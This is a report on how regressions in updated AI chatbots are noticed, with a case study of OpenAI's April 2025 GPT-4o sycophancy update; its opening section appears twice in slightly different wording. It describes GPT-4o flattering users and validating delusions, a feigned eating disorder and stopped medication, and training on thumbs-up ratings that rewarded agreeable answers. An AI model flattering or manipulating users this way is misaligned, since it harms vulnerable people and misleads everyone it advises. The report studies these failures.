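# How quickly, and through which channels, regressions in updated AI models are noticed

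## How deployed AI models change, and how detection delay is measured

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs mostly on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it at any time without the user installing anything, or even knowing. Most updates aim to improve the system, but some also make it worse at something. It may begin to flatter users, forget what they told it ten minutes earlier, or put a foreign word in an English sentence. A regression is a change for the worse that an update causes in a system already in use. A silent update is one that the developer makes without telling users. Between 2023 and 2026, the public noticed a fair number of regressions in the best-known systems, a few within hours and others only after months. Comparing them requires knowing what changed in each case and when the key events happened, both of which are harder to establish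 than they may seem.

### Four layers under one name

A product can keep its name while the developer changes any of at least four things beneath it.

The deepest layer is the weights, the very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determines how the model continues a text. Changing them means training again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers take a base model and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or by other models. They then have it write its own answers, score these with a mix of reward signals (correctness, safety, whether users like them) and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In about a year, OpenAI put five major updates of this kind into ChatGPT, all under the name GPT-4o. A regression at this layer might, for example, be a retrained chatbot that writes livelier prose but gets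 more dates wrong.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Developers can rewrite it without training the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make the model's default personality more conversational. In a hypothetical case, a new line asking for brevity might lead a chatbot to leave out the warning about a drug's maximum dose.

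The serving infrastructure sits between the user's request and the model's weights. It includes the chips, the router that picks a server for each request, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the sampling code that chooses each next word from the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each needing its own optimisations (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). (A postmortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, when and why.) As a hypothetical example of a fault in this infrastructure, the router might send one request in a hundred to a wrongly configured server, which returns garbled answers.

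The harness is the product software around the model, which manages its context, tools and settings. It matters most in coding assistants, where it determines which files and earlier messages the model sees and how long the model reasons by default. For example, if a new version discarded the first half of long sessions, the assistant might propose a repair that had already failed. Harnesses change fast. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, went from version 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 in the working week covered by the company's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

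Users see only the answers, so they have trouble telling the layers apart. This causes many misunderstandings, because a developer can truthfully say that the model has not changed even though the product has become worse. When Anthropic explained a run of Claude Code faults in April 2026, its developer account wrote that "The models themselves didn't regress", as quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*. The faults were in the harness, and the users who had complained were right about what they saw.

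### What users are told, and who gets which version

AI companies make their firmest promises about model stability to programmers who use the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID; a new version gets a new ID. The promise doesn't cover the router, classifiers and sampling logic, which Anthropic says can change. It adds that if a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. OpenAI's position is similar. Simon Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, quotes OpenAI research manager Ted Sanders as saying that the company never silently changes API models, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. The model behind a name of this kind can change. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* records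 that on 24 June 2026 the company moved `chat-latest` to the model then in use in ChatGPT.

Providers offer fixed versions because updates rarely improve performance on every task. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, includes a 2023 statement in which the company acknowledged that a new model may do worse on some tasks even when most metrics have improved.

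People who use the chat products have no such option. In 2023, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick said that API models were static. Willison, in *Logan Kilpatrick (OpenAI)*, pointed out that this statement left out ChatGPT, which he suspected of changing more often. ChatGPT's models do change while keeping the same names, and what OpenAI tells users about the changes varies. In its release notes for an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. The entry for the April 2025 GPT-4o update mentioned "subtle changes" to how the model responds. OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced that update proactively and had said too little in the notes. Updates can therefore be "silent" to different degrees, and even one listed in a changelog can surprise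 nearly every user.

Updates also do not reach everyone at once. Developers often begin with a canary deployment, a release to a small share of traffic to catch faults early. They also run A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Two people can therefore use the same chatbot on the same day and get different versions. Feature flags, which turn a piece of code on or off for chosen users, further increase the number of different versions in use. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team behind OpenAI's coding assistant Codex removed more than 60 flags during one investigation and had 80 left to remove.

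Sometimes the split between model versions is ongoing. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an update that gave the Chat part of the product a new version of the model and left the old one in the Work and Codex parts. Both versions had the same name. Infrastructure faults can also divide users. During Claude's problems in August 2025, Anthropic described the routing as "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing. In such cases, the first person to report a regression will hear from other users, truthfully, that everything works for them.

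### Five dates and four intervals

A complete case has four intervals, calculated from five dates: the day the change goes live, the day of the first public report describing it, the day the developer publicly admits a problem, the day its engineers find the cause, and the day the fix is complete.

- Noticing delay: from the change going live to the first public report.
- Acknowledgement delay: from the first public report to the developer's admission.
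- Repair delay: from the admission to the completed fix or rollback (a return to the version in use before the update).
- Exposure window: from the change going live to the end of its effect on users.

The first three add up to the fourth when the completed fix ends the effect. In an invented example, a developer retrains a travel chatbot on 3 March, and the new version makes time zone errors. On 6 March a user posts an itinerary that has her flight landing before it takes off. The developer admits the problem on 14 March. The table shows two possible endings, one in which engineers fix the fault after the admission and one in which they had already fixed it quietly.

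| | Repair after admission | Quiet repair first |
|---|---|---|
| Change live | 3 March | 3 March |
| First public report | 6 March | 6 March |
| Acknowledgement | 14 March | 14 March |
| Cause found | 17 March | 10 March |
| Fix complete | 20 March | 12 March |
| Noticing delay | 3 days | 3 days |
| Acknowledgement delay | 8 days | 8 days |
| Repair delay | 6 days | −2 days |
| Exposure window | 17 days | 9 days |

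The repair delay in the second column is negative because Anthropic fixed the three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 on 7, 10 and 20 April, before it published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April. Fixing faults before explaining them shortens users' exposure, but users may have spent that entire time hearing nothing or doubting their own judgement.

The date engineers found the cause shows whether a long repair was spent on diagnosis or on the fix, although none of the four intervals uses it. This date can fall after the fix, because engineers can roll back an update knowing only that the old version was better. Some cases have no first public report. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. If no user had complained by then,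 the noticing delay cannot be calculated.

### Where the dates come from

The start date of a regression usually comes only from the developer, and usually becomes public only in a postmortem. Outsiders can seldom check it. The main exception is a regression in a harness whose code is public, because they can look through past versions of the code, which they can't do for a change in weights. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch used the public code history to trace a fault in Codex to a release on 1 October 2025, 99 days before reporting it on 8 January 2026.

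The developers' own dates are also inconsistent. OpenAI first gives 25 April as the rollout date for the GPT-4o update, but later in the same account says the rollout began on the 24th. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August 2025 for one change to its sampling code. The incident report on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists 5 September as the end of the effects of what appears to be the same fault, whereas the postmortem dates the first rollback to the 4th. Time zones may explain part of this. For example, a notice stamped 00:15 UTC on 9 September was posted on the afternoon of the 8th in San Francisco. A one-day error hardly matters for a regression that lasted months, but it can double or halve the measured noticing delay for one that users caught over a weekend.

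The end date depends on which users are counted. Anthropic deployed the fix for its routing fault on 4 September 2025, the date listed on its status page as the end of the problem. The rollout reached the last outside platform, Amazon's, by 18 September. Counted from 5 August, the exposure window is 30 days if it ends on 4 September and 44 if it ends on 18 September, although only a very small share of Amazon's traffic was ever affected. Users who install a harness on their own machines stay exposed to a fault until they update, even if a fix is already available.

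The first report is only the earliest one that anyone has found. Older posts may be in a private group or in another language, or their authors may have deleted them. If the start date is right, the measured noticing delay is therefore an upper bound, and any excess in it makes the measured acknowledgement delay too short by the same amount. This error does not affect the exposure window, so it is the more reliable figure when the developer's dates are correct.

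Acknowledgements are easy to date because they come in timestamped posts, but deciding what counts as one takes judgement. As complaints about Claude Code mounted in 2026, the head of the product, Boris Cherny, attributed the recent changes mainly to product choices, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. He replied publicly but did not admit that anything was wrong, so counting his reply as an acknowledgement would be generous. Status pages also have precise times, but developers use them mostly for outages. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025), for example, tracks failed requests to the minute, but a fluent, wrong answer would not count as a failed request. Press reports are useful mainly for setting a latest possible date for the first complaint. Their details are second-hand and can be wrong. Mint, for example, presents Anthropic's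 caching change of 26 March and the bug inside it as if they had arrived at different times.

### Regression, trade-off, or no change at all

Some complaints that a model got worse describe a deliberate trade-off rather than a regression. The developer gave up something these users would rather have kept in order to gain something else. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, a trade-off it made after observing that users preferred faster answers. The same update shortened the Extended thinking time by mistake, which was a regression. OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February, giving an exposure window of 25 days. Users who noticed shallower answers at the Standard or Extended setting could not have told from the answers alone whether the change was deliberate.

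Whether a change counts as a bug depends on what the developer intended, and developers change their minds. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 to cut waiting times and explained this to users inside the product. It reversed the decision five weeks later and has since called it the wrong trade-off. I would not count the change as a bug, since the software did what Anthropic intended.

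## How deployed AI models change, and how detection delay is measured

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs mostly on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it at any time without users installing anything or knowing about the change. Developers intend most updates to improve the system, but some also make it worse in some way: it begins to flatter users, forgets what they told it ten minutes earlier, or drops a foreign word into an English sentence. A regression is a change for the worse that an update causes in a system already in use. A silent update is one that the developer makes without telling users. Between 2023 and 2026, the public noticed a fair number of regressions in the best-known systems, a few within hours and others only after months. Comparing these cases requires knowing what changed in each and when the key events happened, both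 of which are harder to establish than they sound.

### Four layers under one name

A product can keep its name while the developer changes any of at least four things beneath it.

The deepest layer is the weights, the very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model continues a text. Changing them means training the model again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this is done. Engineers fine-tune a base model on good answers from people or other models. They then have it write its own answers, score these with a mix of reward signals (correctness, safety, whether users like them) and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI put five major updates of this kind into ChatGPT in about a year, all under the name GPT-4o. In a hypothetical regression at this layer, a retrained chatbot writes livelier prose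 but gets more dates wrong.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It is ordinary text, so the developer can rewrite it without training the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make the model's default personality more conversational. In a hypothetical case, a new line asking for brevity could lead the chatbot to leave out the warning about a drug's maximum dose.

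The serving infrastructure sits between the user's request and the model's weights. It includes the chips, the router that picks a server for each request, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the sampling code that chooses each next word from the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists three families of chips on which Claude runs, each needing its own optimisations. (A postmortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, when and why.) As a hypothetical example, the router might send one request in a hundred to a wrongly configured server, which returns garbled answers.

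The harness is the product software around the model, which manages its context, tools and settings. It matters most in coding assistants, where it determines which files and earlier messages the model receives and how long the model reasons by default. For example, if a new version discarded the first half of long sessions, the assistant could propose a repair that had already failed. Harnesses change quickly. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, went from version 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 in one working week, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

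Users see only the answers, so the layers are hard for them to tell apart. Developers and users often misunderstand each other as a result, because a developer can truthfully say that the model has not changed while the product has become worse. When Anthropic explained a run of Claude Code faults in April 2026, its developer account wrote that "The models themselves didn't regress", as quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* The faults were in the harness, and users had reason to complain of worse results.

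### What users learn, and who gets which version

Programmers who use a model through the API, the interface by which other software calls it, get the firmest promises that it will not change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID; a new version gets a new ID. The promise does not cover the serving infrastructure, so the router, classifiers and sampling logic can change. Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. Simon Willison (2025), who writes a blog on language models, quotes the OpenAI research manager Ted Sanders as saying that OpenAI never silently changes API models, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. The model behind a name of this kind can change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company switched `chat-latest`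 on 24 June 2026 to the model then in use in ChatGPT.

Providers offer fixed versions because updates rarely improve a model on every task. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes a 2023 statement in which the company acknowledges that a new model may do worse on some tasks even when most metrics have improved.

People who use the chat products get no such guarantee. In 2023, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick said that API models were static. Willison pointed out in *Logan Kilpatrick (OpenAI)* that this statement left out ChatGPT, which he suspected changed more often. ChatGPT's models do change while keeping the same names, and what OpenAI tells users about the changes varies. In its notes on an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating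 such differences was still a research problem. The entry for the April 2025 GPT-4o update in the same notes mentioned "subtle changes" to how the model responds. OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced this update proactively and that its notes gave too little information. Updates can therefore be silent to different degrees, since even one listed in a changelog can surprise nearly every user.

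Updates also don't reach everyone at once. Developers often begin with a canary deployment, a release to a small share of traffic so that faults show early. They also run A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Two colleagues using the same chatbot on the same day can therefore get different versions of it. Feature flags, which turn pieces of code on or off without a new release, increase the number of possible configurations. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team behind OpenAI's coding assistant Codex removed more than 60 flags during one investigation and still had 80 left to remove.

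Sometimes users stay split between versions after an update. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Chat got a new version of the model on 6 August 2026, while Work and Codex kept the old one under the same name. Infrastructure faults can also divide users. During Claude's problems in August 2025, Anthropic described the routing as "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing. In such cases, the first person to report a regression will hear from people who truthfully say that everything works for them.

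### Five dates and four intervals

A complete case has five dates: when the change goes live, when the first public report describing it appears, when the developer publicly admits a problem, when its engineers find the cause, and when the fix is complete. These dates define four intervals.

- Noticing delay: from the change going live to the first public report.
- Acknowledgement delay: from the first public report to the developer's admission.
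- Repair delay: from the admission to the completed fix or rollback (a return to the version in use before the update).
- Exposure window: from the change going live to the end of its effect on users.

If the effect ends when the fix is completed, the first three add up to the fourth. Suppose a developer releases a retrained travel chatbot on 3 March, and the new version confuses time zones. On 6 March a user posts an itinerary that has her landing before she takes off. The developer admits the problem on 14 March. The table shows two possible endings, one in which engineers fix the fault after the admission and one in which they have already quietly fixed it.

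| | Repair after admission | Quiet repair first |
|---|---|---|
| Change live | 3 March | 3 March |
| First public report | 6 March | 6 March |
| Acknowledgement | 14 March | 14 March |
| Cause found | 17 March | 10 March |
| Fix complete | 20 March | 12 March |
| Noticing delay | 3 days | 3 days |
| Acknowledgement delay | 8 days | 8 days |
| Repair delay | 6 days | −2 days |
| Exposure window | 17 days | 9 days |

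Repair delays are sometimes negative, meaning that the fix comes before the announcement. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, the company fixed that spring's three Claude Code faults on 7, 10 and 20 April. An earlier fix shortens the exposure window, but users may have spent all of it hearing nothing or doubting their own judgement.

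None of the four intervals uses the date on which engineers found the cause, but that date shows whether a long repair was spent on diagnosis or on the remedy. Engineers can also find the cause after the fix, since they only need to know that the old version was better to roll back to it. Some cases may lack a first public report. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. If no user had complained by then, the noticing delay cannot be calculated.

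### Where the dates come from

The developer is usually the only source for a regression's start date, and usually publishes it only in a postmortem, after the regression is over. Outsiders can seldom check the date, because a change to the weights on a developer's own servers leaves no public record. The main exception is a regression in a harness whose code is public. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch used the public code history to trace a fault in Codex to a release of 1 October 2025, 99 days before reporting it on 8 January 2026.

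The developers' own dates are also inconsistent. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update first gives the rollout date as 25 April, then later gives the start as the 24th. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August 2025 for one change to its sampling code. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, gives 5 September as the end of the effects of what appears to be the same fault, whereas the postmortem dates the first rollback to the 4th. Time zones may explain some of these discrepancies. For example, a notice stamped 00:15 UTC on 9 September was posted on the afternoon of the 8th, San Francisco time. A one-day error hardly matters for a regression that lasted months, but it can double or halve the measured noticing delay for one that users caught over a weekend.

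The end date of an exposure window depends on which users are counted. Anthropic deployed the fix for its routing fault on 4 September 2025, the date its status page gives for the end of the problem. The rollout reached the last outside platform, Amazon's, by 18 September. Counted from 5 August, the window is 30 days if it ends on 4 September and 44 if it ends on 18 September, although the fault affected only a very small share of Amazon's traffic. When people install a harness on their own machines, each user remains exposed until they update.

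The first report used in these measurements is only the earliest one that somebody has found. Earlier posts may be in a private group or another language, or may have since been deleted. If the start date is right, the measured noticing delay is therefore an upper bound, and the measured acknowledgement delay is too short by as much as the noticing delay is too long. This error doesn't affect the exposure window, which is therefore more reliable when the developer's dates are accurate.

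Acknowledgements are easy to date because they come in timestamped posts, but deciding what counts as one takes judgement. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that, while complaints about Claude Code were mounting in 2026, the head of the product, Boris Cherny, attributed the recent changes mainly to product choices. He replied publicly but did not admit that anything was wrong, so it would be generous to count his reply as an acknowledgement. Status pages also give precise times, but many of their entries concern outages. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025), for example, tracks failed requests to the minute, and a fluent but wrong answer would not be counted among them. Press reports are useful mainly for setting a latest possible date for the first complaint. Their details are second-hand and can be wrong. Mint, for example, presents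 Anthropic's caching change of 26 March and the bug inside it as if they had arrived at different times.

### Regression, trade-off, or no change at all

Some complaints that a model got worse describe a deliberate trade-off rather than a regression. The developer gave up something these users would rather have kept in order to gain something else. One ChatGPT update contained both kinds of change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster answers. The same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. Only the Extended change was a regression, with an exposure window of 25 days, but users could not have distinguished it from the deliberate changes by the answers alone.

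The line between a bug and a deliberate change depends on what the developer intended, and developers change their minds. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to cut waiting times, and explained this to users inside the product. Five weeks later it reversed the decision, which it now calls the wrong trade-off. The case is hard to class as a bug because the software worked as intended, but users got weaker answers by default and Anthropic eventually agreed with them.

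Users also complain steadily when a model has not changed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so anyone can have a run of bad answers, and people grow used to what impressed them at first and bring harder tasks. In the second half of 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied any significant change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The way people use a model can also shift without anyone deciding it. When Tibo and colleagues on the Codex team looked into complaints in October 2025, they found several small faults but no single large one. They also found that users were connecting more and more tools, and that more sessions were running long enough for the harness to summarise the conversation and start afresh from the summary, which lowers accuracy each time.

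Such a verdict is provisional. The investigation missed a fault that was live throughout October 2025. johnzfitch reported it in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault cannot explain the September complaints, which came before the faulty release, and it is unknown how many of the later complaints it explains.

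## Social media: the GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Most of the known complaints appeared on X and Reddit, where posts are dated, so the case can be followed almost day by day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

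### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. That Friday Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The same day he replied to a user who had written that GPT-4o was "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed that "it glazes too much" (internet slang for excessive praise) and promised a fix. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) dates his reply to 25 April, as does the copy in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass kisser* (2025).

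Screenshots began to spread widely on Saturday. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025) has a dated collection of them. The X user @nptacek got over 7,000 likes in a day for a screenshot of an answer that began "BRO. YES. OH MY GOD." A similar screenshot on Reddit's ChatGPT forum got more than 26,000 upvotes in two days.

On Sunday, 27 April, the most popular of the collected posts reached 21,000 likes within a day. A Reddit user published a prompt that people could save to ChatGPT's memory to make it "go cold". Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He said some fixes would come that day and others during the week. OpenAI later wrote that by that Sunday it was clear the model's behaviour was not meeting the company's expectations.

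The first fix, late on Sunday night, was a change to the system prompt. In its postmortem, OpenAI credited the change with reducing much of the harm but gave no measurement. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, guessed that the engineers had removed a line telling the model to match the user's "vibe", which OpenAI had not confirmed. A new prompt was unlikely to be enough. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is part of the weights and can't simply be switched off.

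OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would have it later that day.

### Counting the days

The update was live for at least some users for about five days, from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback. PC Gamer instead reported that OpenAI rolled it back 48 hours after release, which is closer to the time Altman took to post his Sunday admission. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts the whole episode at about 3.5 days, a fair estimate for someone who received the update on Friday and lost it on Monday night or Tuesday. The newsletter Big Machines (2025) puts it at a week.

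The other intervals depend on which posts count. The user whose complaint Altman answered on Friday wrote "lately", so they may have been describing the version before the update. Altman replied briefly and did not say which version he meant. A stricter count would start with Saturday's screenshots and treat Sunday's post, where specific updates were blamed, as the acknowledgement.

| | Friday's exchange counts | Only later posts count |
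|---|---|---|
| Rollout begins | 24 April | 24 April |
| First public report | 25 April | 26 April |
| Acknowledgement | 25 April | 27 April |
| Rollback complete | 29 April | 29 April |
| Noticing delay | 1 day | 2 days |
| Acknowledgement delay | 0 days | 1 day |
| Repair delay | 4 days | 2 days |
| Exposure window | 5 days | 5 days |

Either way, the case was fast. But the table assumes the trouble began on 24 April, and users had been complaining about flattery before then. On 18 April, Craig Weiss wrote on X, "ChatGPT is suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met", in a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025). Three days later, Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) reported on the complaints. According to Briefly's summary of an article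 with the same headline, they had been going on since late March.

OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and eWeek traces the problem to that update. Willison complained at the time that the release notes amounted to a single post on X. The post promised better handling of detailed instructions, more intuition and creativity, and fewer emojis, but did not mention flattery. If the March update introduced the fault, Weiss posted 22 days after the change and Altman first admitted the problem 29 days after it. An undated complaint from late March would make the time to first notice much shorter, but would not change the time to a public admission.

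There were probably two regressions, with the second adding to the first. The smaller one, in March, led to weeks of complaints that would have been hard to distinguish from the usual claims that a model has got worse. After the larger one, in April, the same complaints became a news story over a weekend. This may have happened so quickly partly because people already had a name, from March, for what they were seeing.

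### How the screenshots spread

A flattering answer is easy to share as a screenshot because it fits on a phone screen and readers need no expertise to see what is wrong with it. In the best-known example, a Reddit user presented ChatGPT with a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. ChatGPT replied that the idea was "not just smart — it's genius" and, according to the post's title, advised putting $30,000 into it. The post included the prompt, so any reader with a ChatGPT account could try it within a minute. Complaints about chatbots are rarely this easy to check. For example, readers have to take a good deal on trust when someone says that a model has become worse at long programming tasks.

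When the X user @___frye pointed out ChatGPT's flattery, it responded with more, congratulating him on "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most". A screenshot of the exchange drew over 18,000 likes in a day.

Del Valle's report in The Verge, *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman*, describes a more serious example, a screenshot in which a user says they have stopped taking their medication and can hear radio signals through phone calls. ChatGPT's answer included "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". An editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured reply.

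The editor's result does not show that the screenshot was fake, because the same prompt can produce a bad answer once and a decent one the next time. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, and the editor may have run the test after Sunday night's change to the system prompt. Because answers vary, one alarming screenshot is also very weak evidence of how often such answers occurred. Dozens of similar screenshots from different people are better evidence, but they are still a sample that people selected for being funny or shocking.

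Some of the most worrying examples were staged. VentureBeat (2025) describes a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and received praise for clarity and self-trust. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that someone feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them. I see no reason to dismiss these tests, since the model really gave those answers. But they do mean that most of the people posting could already tell that something was wrong.

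Posts spread between platforms. At 6:14 on Sunday evening, by the time shown in Big Machines, Ashutosh Shrivastava shared a screenshot on X, credited it to a Reddit user, and asked when OpenAI would be "pulling the plug". People with large audiences also posted. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned about tuning models to please people, and Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, reposted concerns about psychological manipulation. By Wednesday several journalists had contacted Willison about the story.

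Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the update on X and was reading complaints there, so they reached him without passing through a support desk. His Friday reply, which had over 1.1 million views within three days, showed users who doubted their own impression that the company shared it. Staff also used Reddit, where Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions hours after the rollback and said that the excessive praise had been unintentional.

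Social media users caught the problem because the flattery was clumsy. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, wrote on X that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to be better at it. Well-judged flattery would look like good advice in a screenshot, so few people would share it.

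### What the feedback buttons showed

ChatGPT users can rate each answer with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below it. In principle, these ratings should have given OpenAI a broader picture than X, since anyone could press a button without writing a post. The ratings from 24 to 28 April are not publicly known. OpenAI says it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", and that the problem was clear by Sunday. It gives no counts, and "user feedback" could mean button presses, messages to the company or social media posts.

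Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have alerted OpenAI to the problem. The company had used them as an extra reward in training this version, and it later concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to win approval may well get plenty of it while becoming worse in other respects. Users in the small trial before release had liked the new version, and Jang said that some people enjoyed its outgoing, emoji-heavy style, particularly for brainstorming. But annoyed users could also have pressed thumbs-down in large numbers. Lambert says people obviously press thumbs-down out of frustration, though he has long wondered who presses thumbs-up.

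The order of events suggests that the buttons played little part in the first admission. Altman conceded the fault publicly on Friday, two days before the problem was clear by OpenAI's account. Either the complaints on X persuaded him first, or he already knew from colleagues, some of whom had found the model slightly off before launch. The buttons may still have influenced the decision to roll back the update.

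### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025, weeks before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began to get puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them that the emails "got it on our radar" as a behaviour the company had not seen before.

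These emails had none of the advantages of the screenshots. They were private, so nobody else could repeat what the writers had done or reply with a similar story. Many of the writers seem to have been delighted, so they had no reason to complain. A weeks-long conversation also can't be shown in one image, and any single answer might look merely friendly.

OpenAI was also not looking for this kind of harm. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not yet scan conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had, however, studied heavy use by analysing survey responses from more than 4,000 users and running a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This finding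 alone did not establish whether heavy use did the damage or people who were already struggling used the chatbot more.

More details emerged slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who had been discussing suicide with the chatbot since March and took his own life in April. His parents sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

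OpenAI switched to a safer default model about five months after the first emails. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, presented his team's work on protecting vulnerable users to the rest of the company. In August OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An October update, about seven months after the first emails, was supposed to make it better at recognising distress. After the August release, Heidecke's team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. The figure is based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and does not show how many people would have been ill anyway.

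The April update cannot explain all of this, because the emails and Raine's conversations about suicide predate it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written after OpenAI's second statement, says that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some people's delusions but that the April version made the problem much worse. It points to a Rolling Stone report and a Reddit thread, so public accounts of the harm existed soon after the rollback, including on social media. But establishing that a chatbot has helped to make someone ill takes much longer than the few seconds needed to recognise a fawning answer, because it requires learning a good deal about that person's life.

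### What the rollback restored

OpenAI at first said only that users were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Accounts differ on which one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to the late-March version, known internally as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

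OpenAI more likely returned to the March version than to the November one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had sources inside the company and give a reason for the choice. OpenAI also wrote in its postmortem of a return to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and the March update came after the November version. The confusion may have come from how OpenAI names its models. When it released the March update, it had not yet given programmers a dated version with the same improvements, so anyone looking for an earlier GPT-4o with a date in its name would have found an older one.

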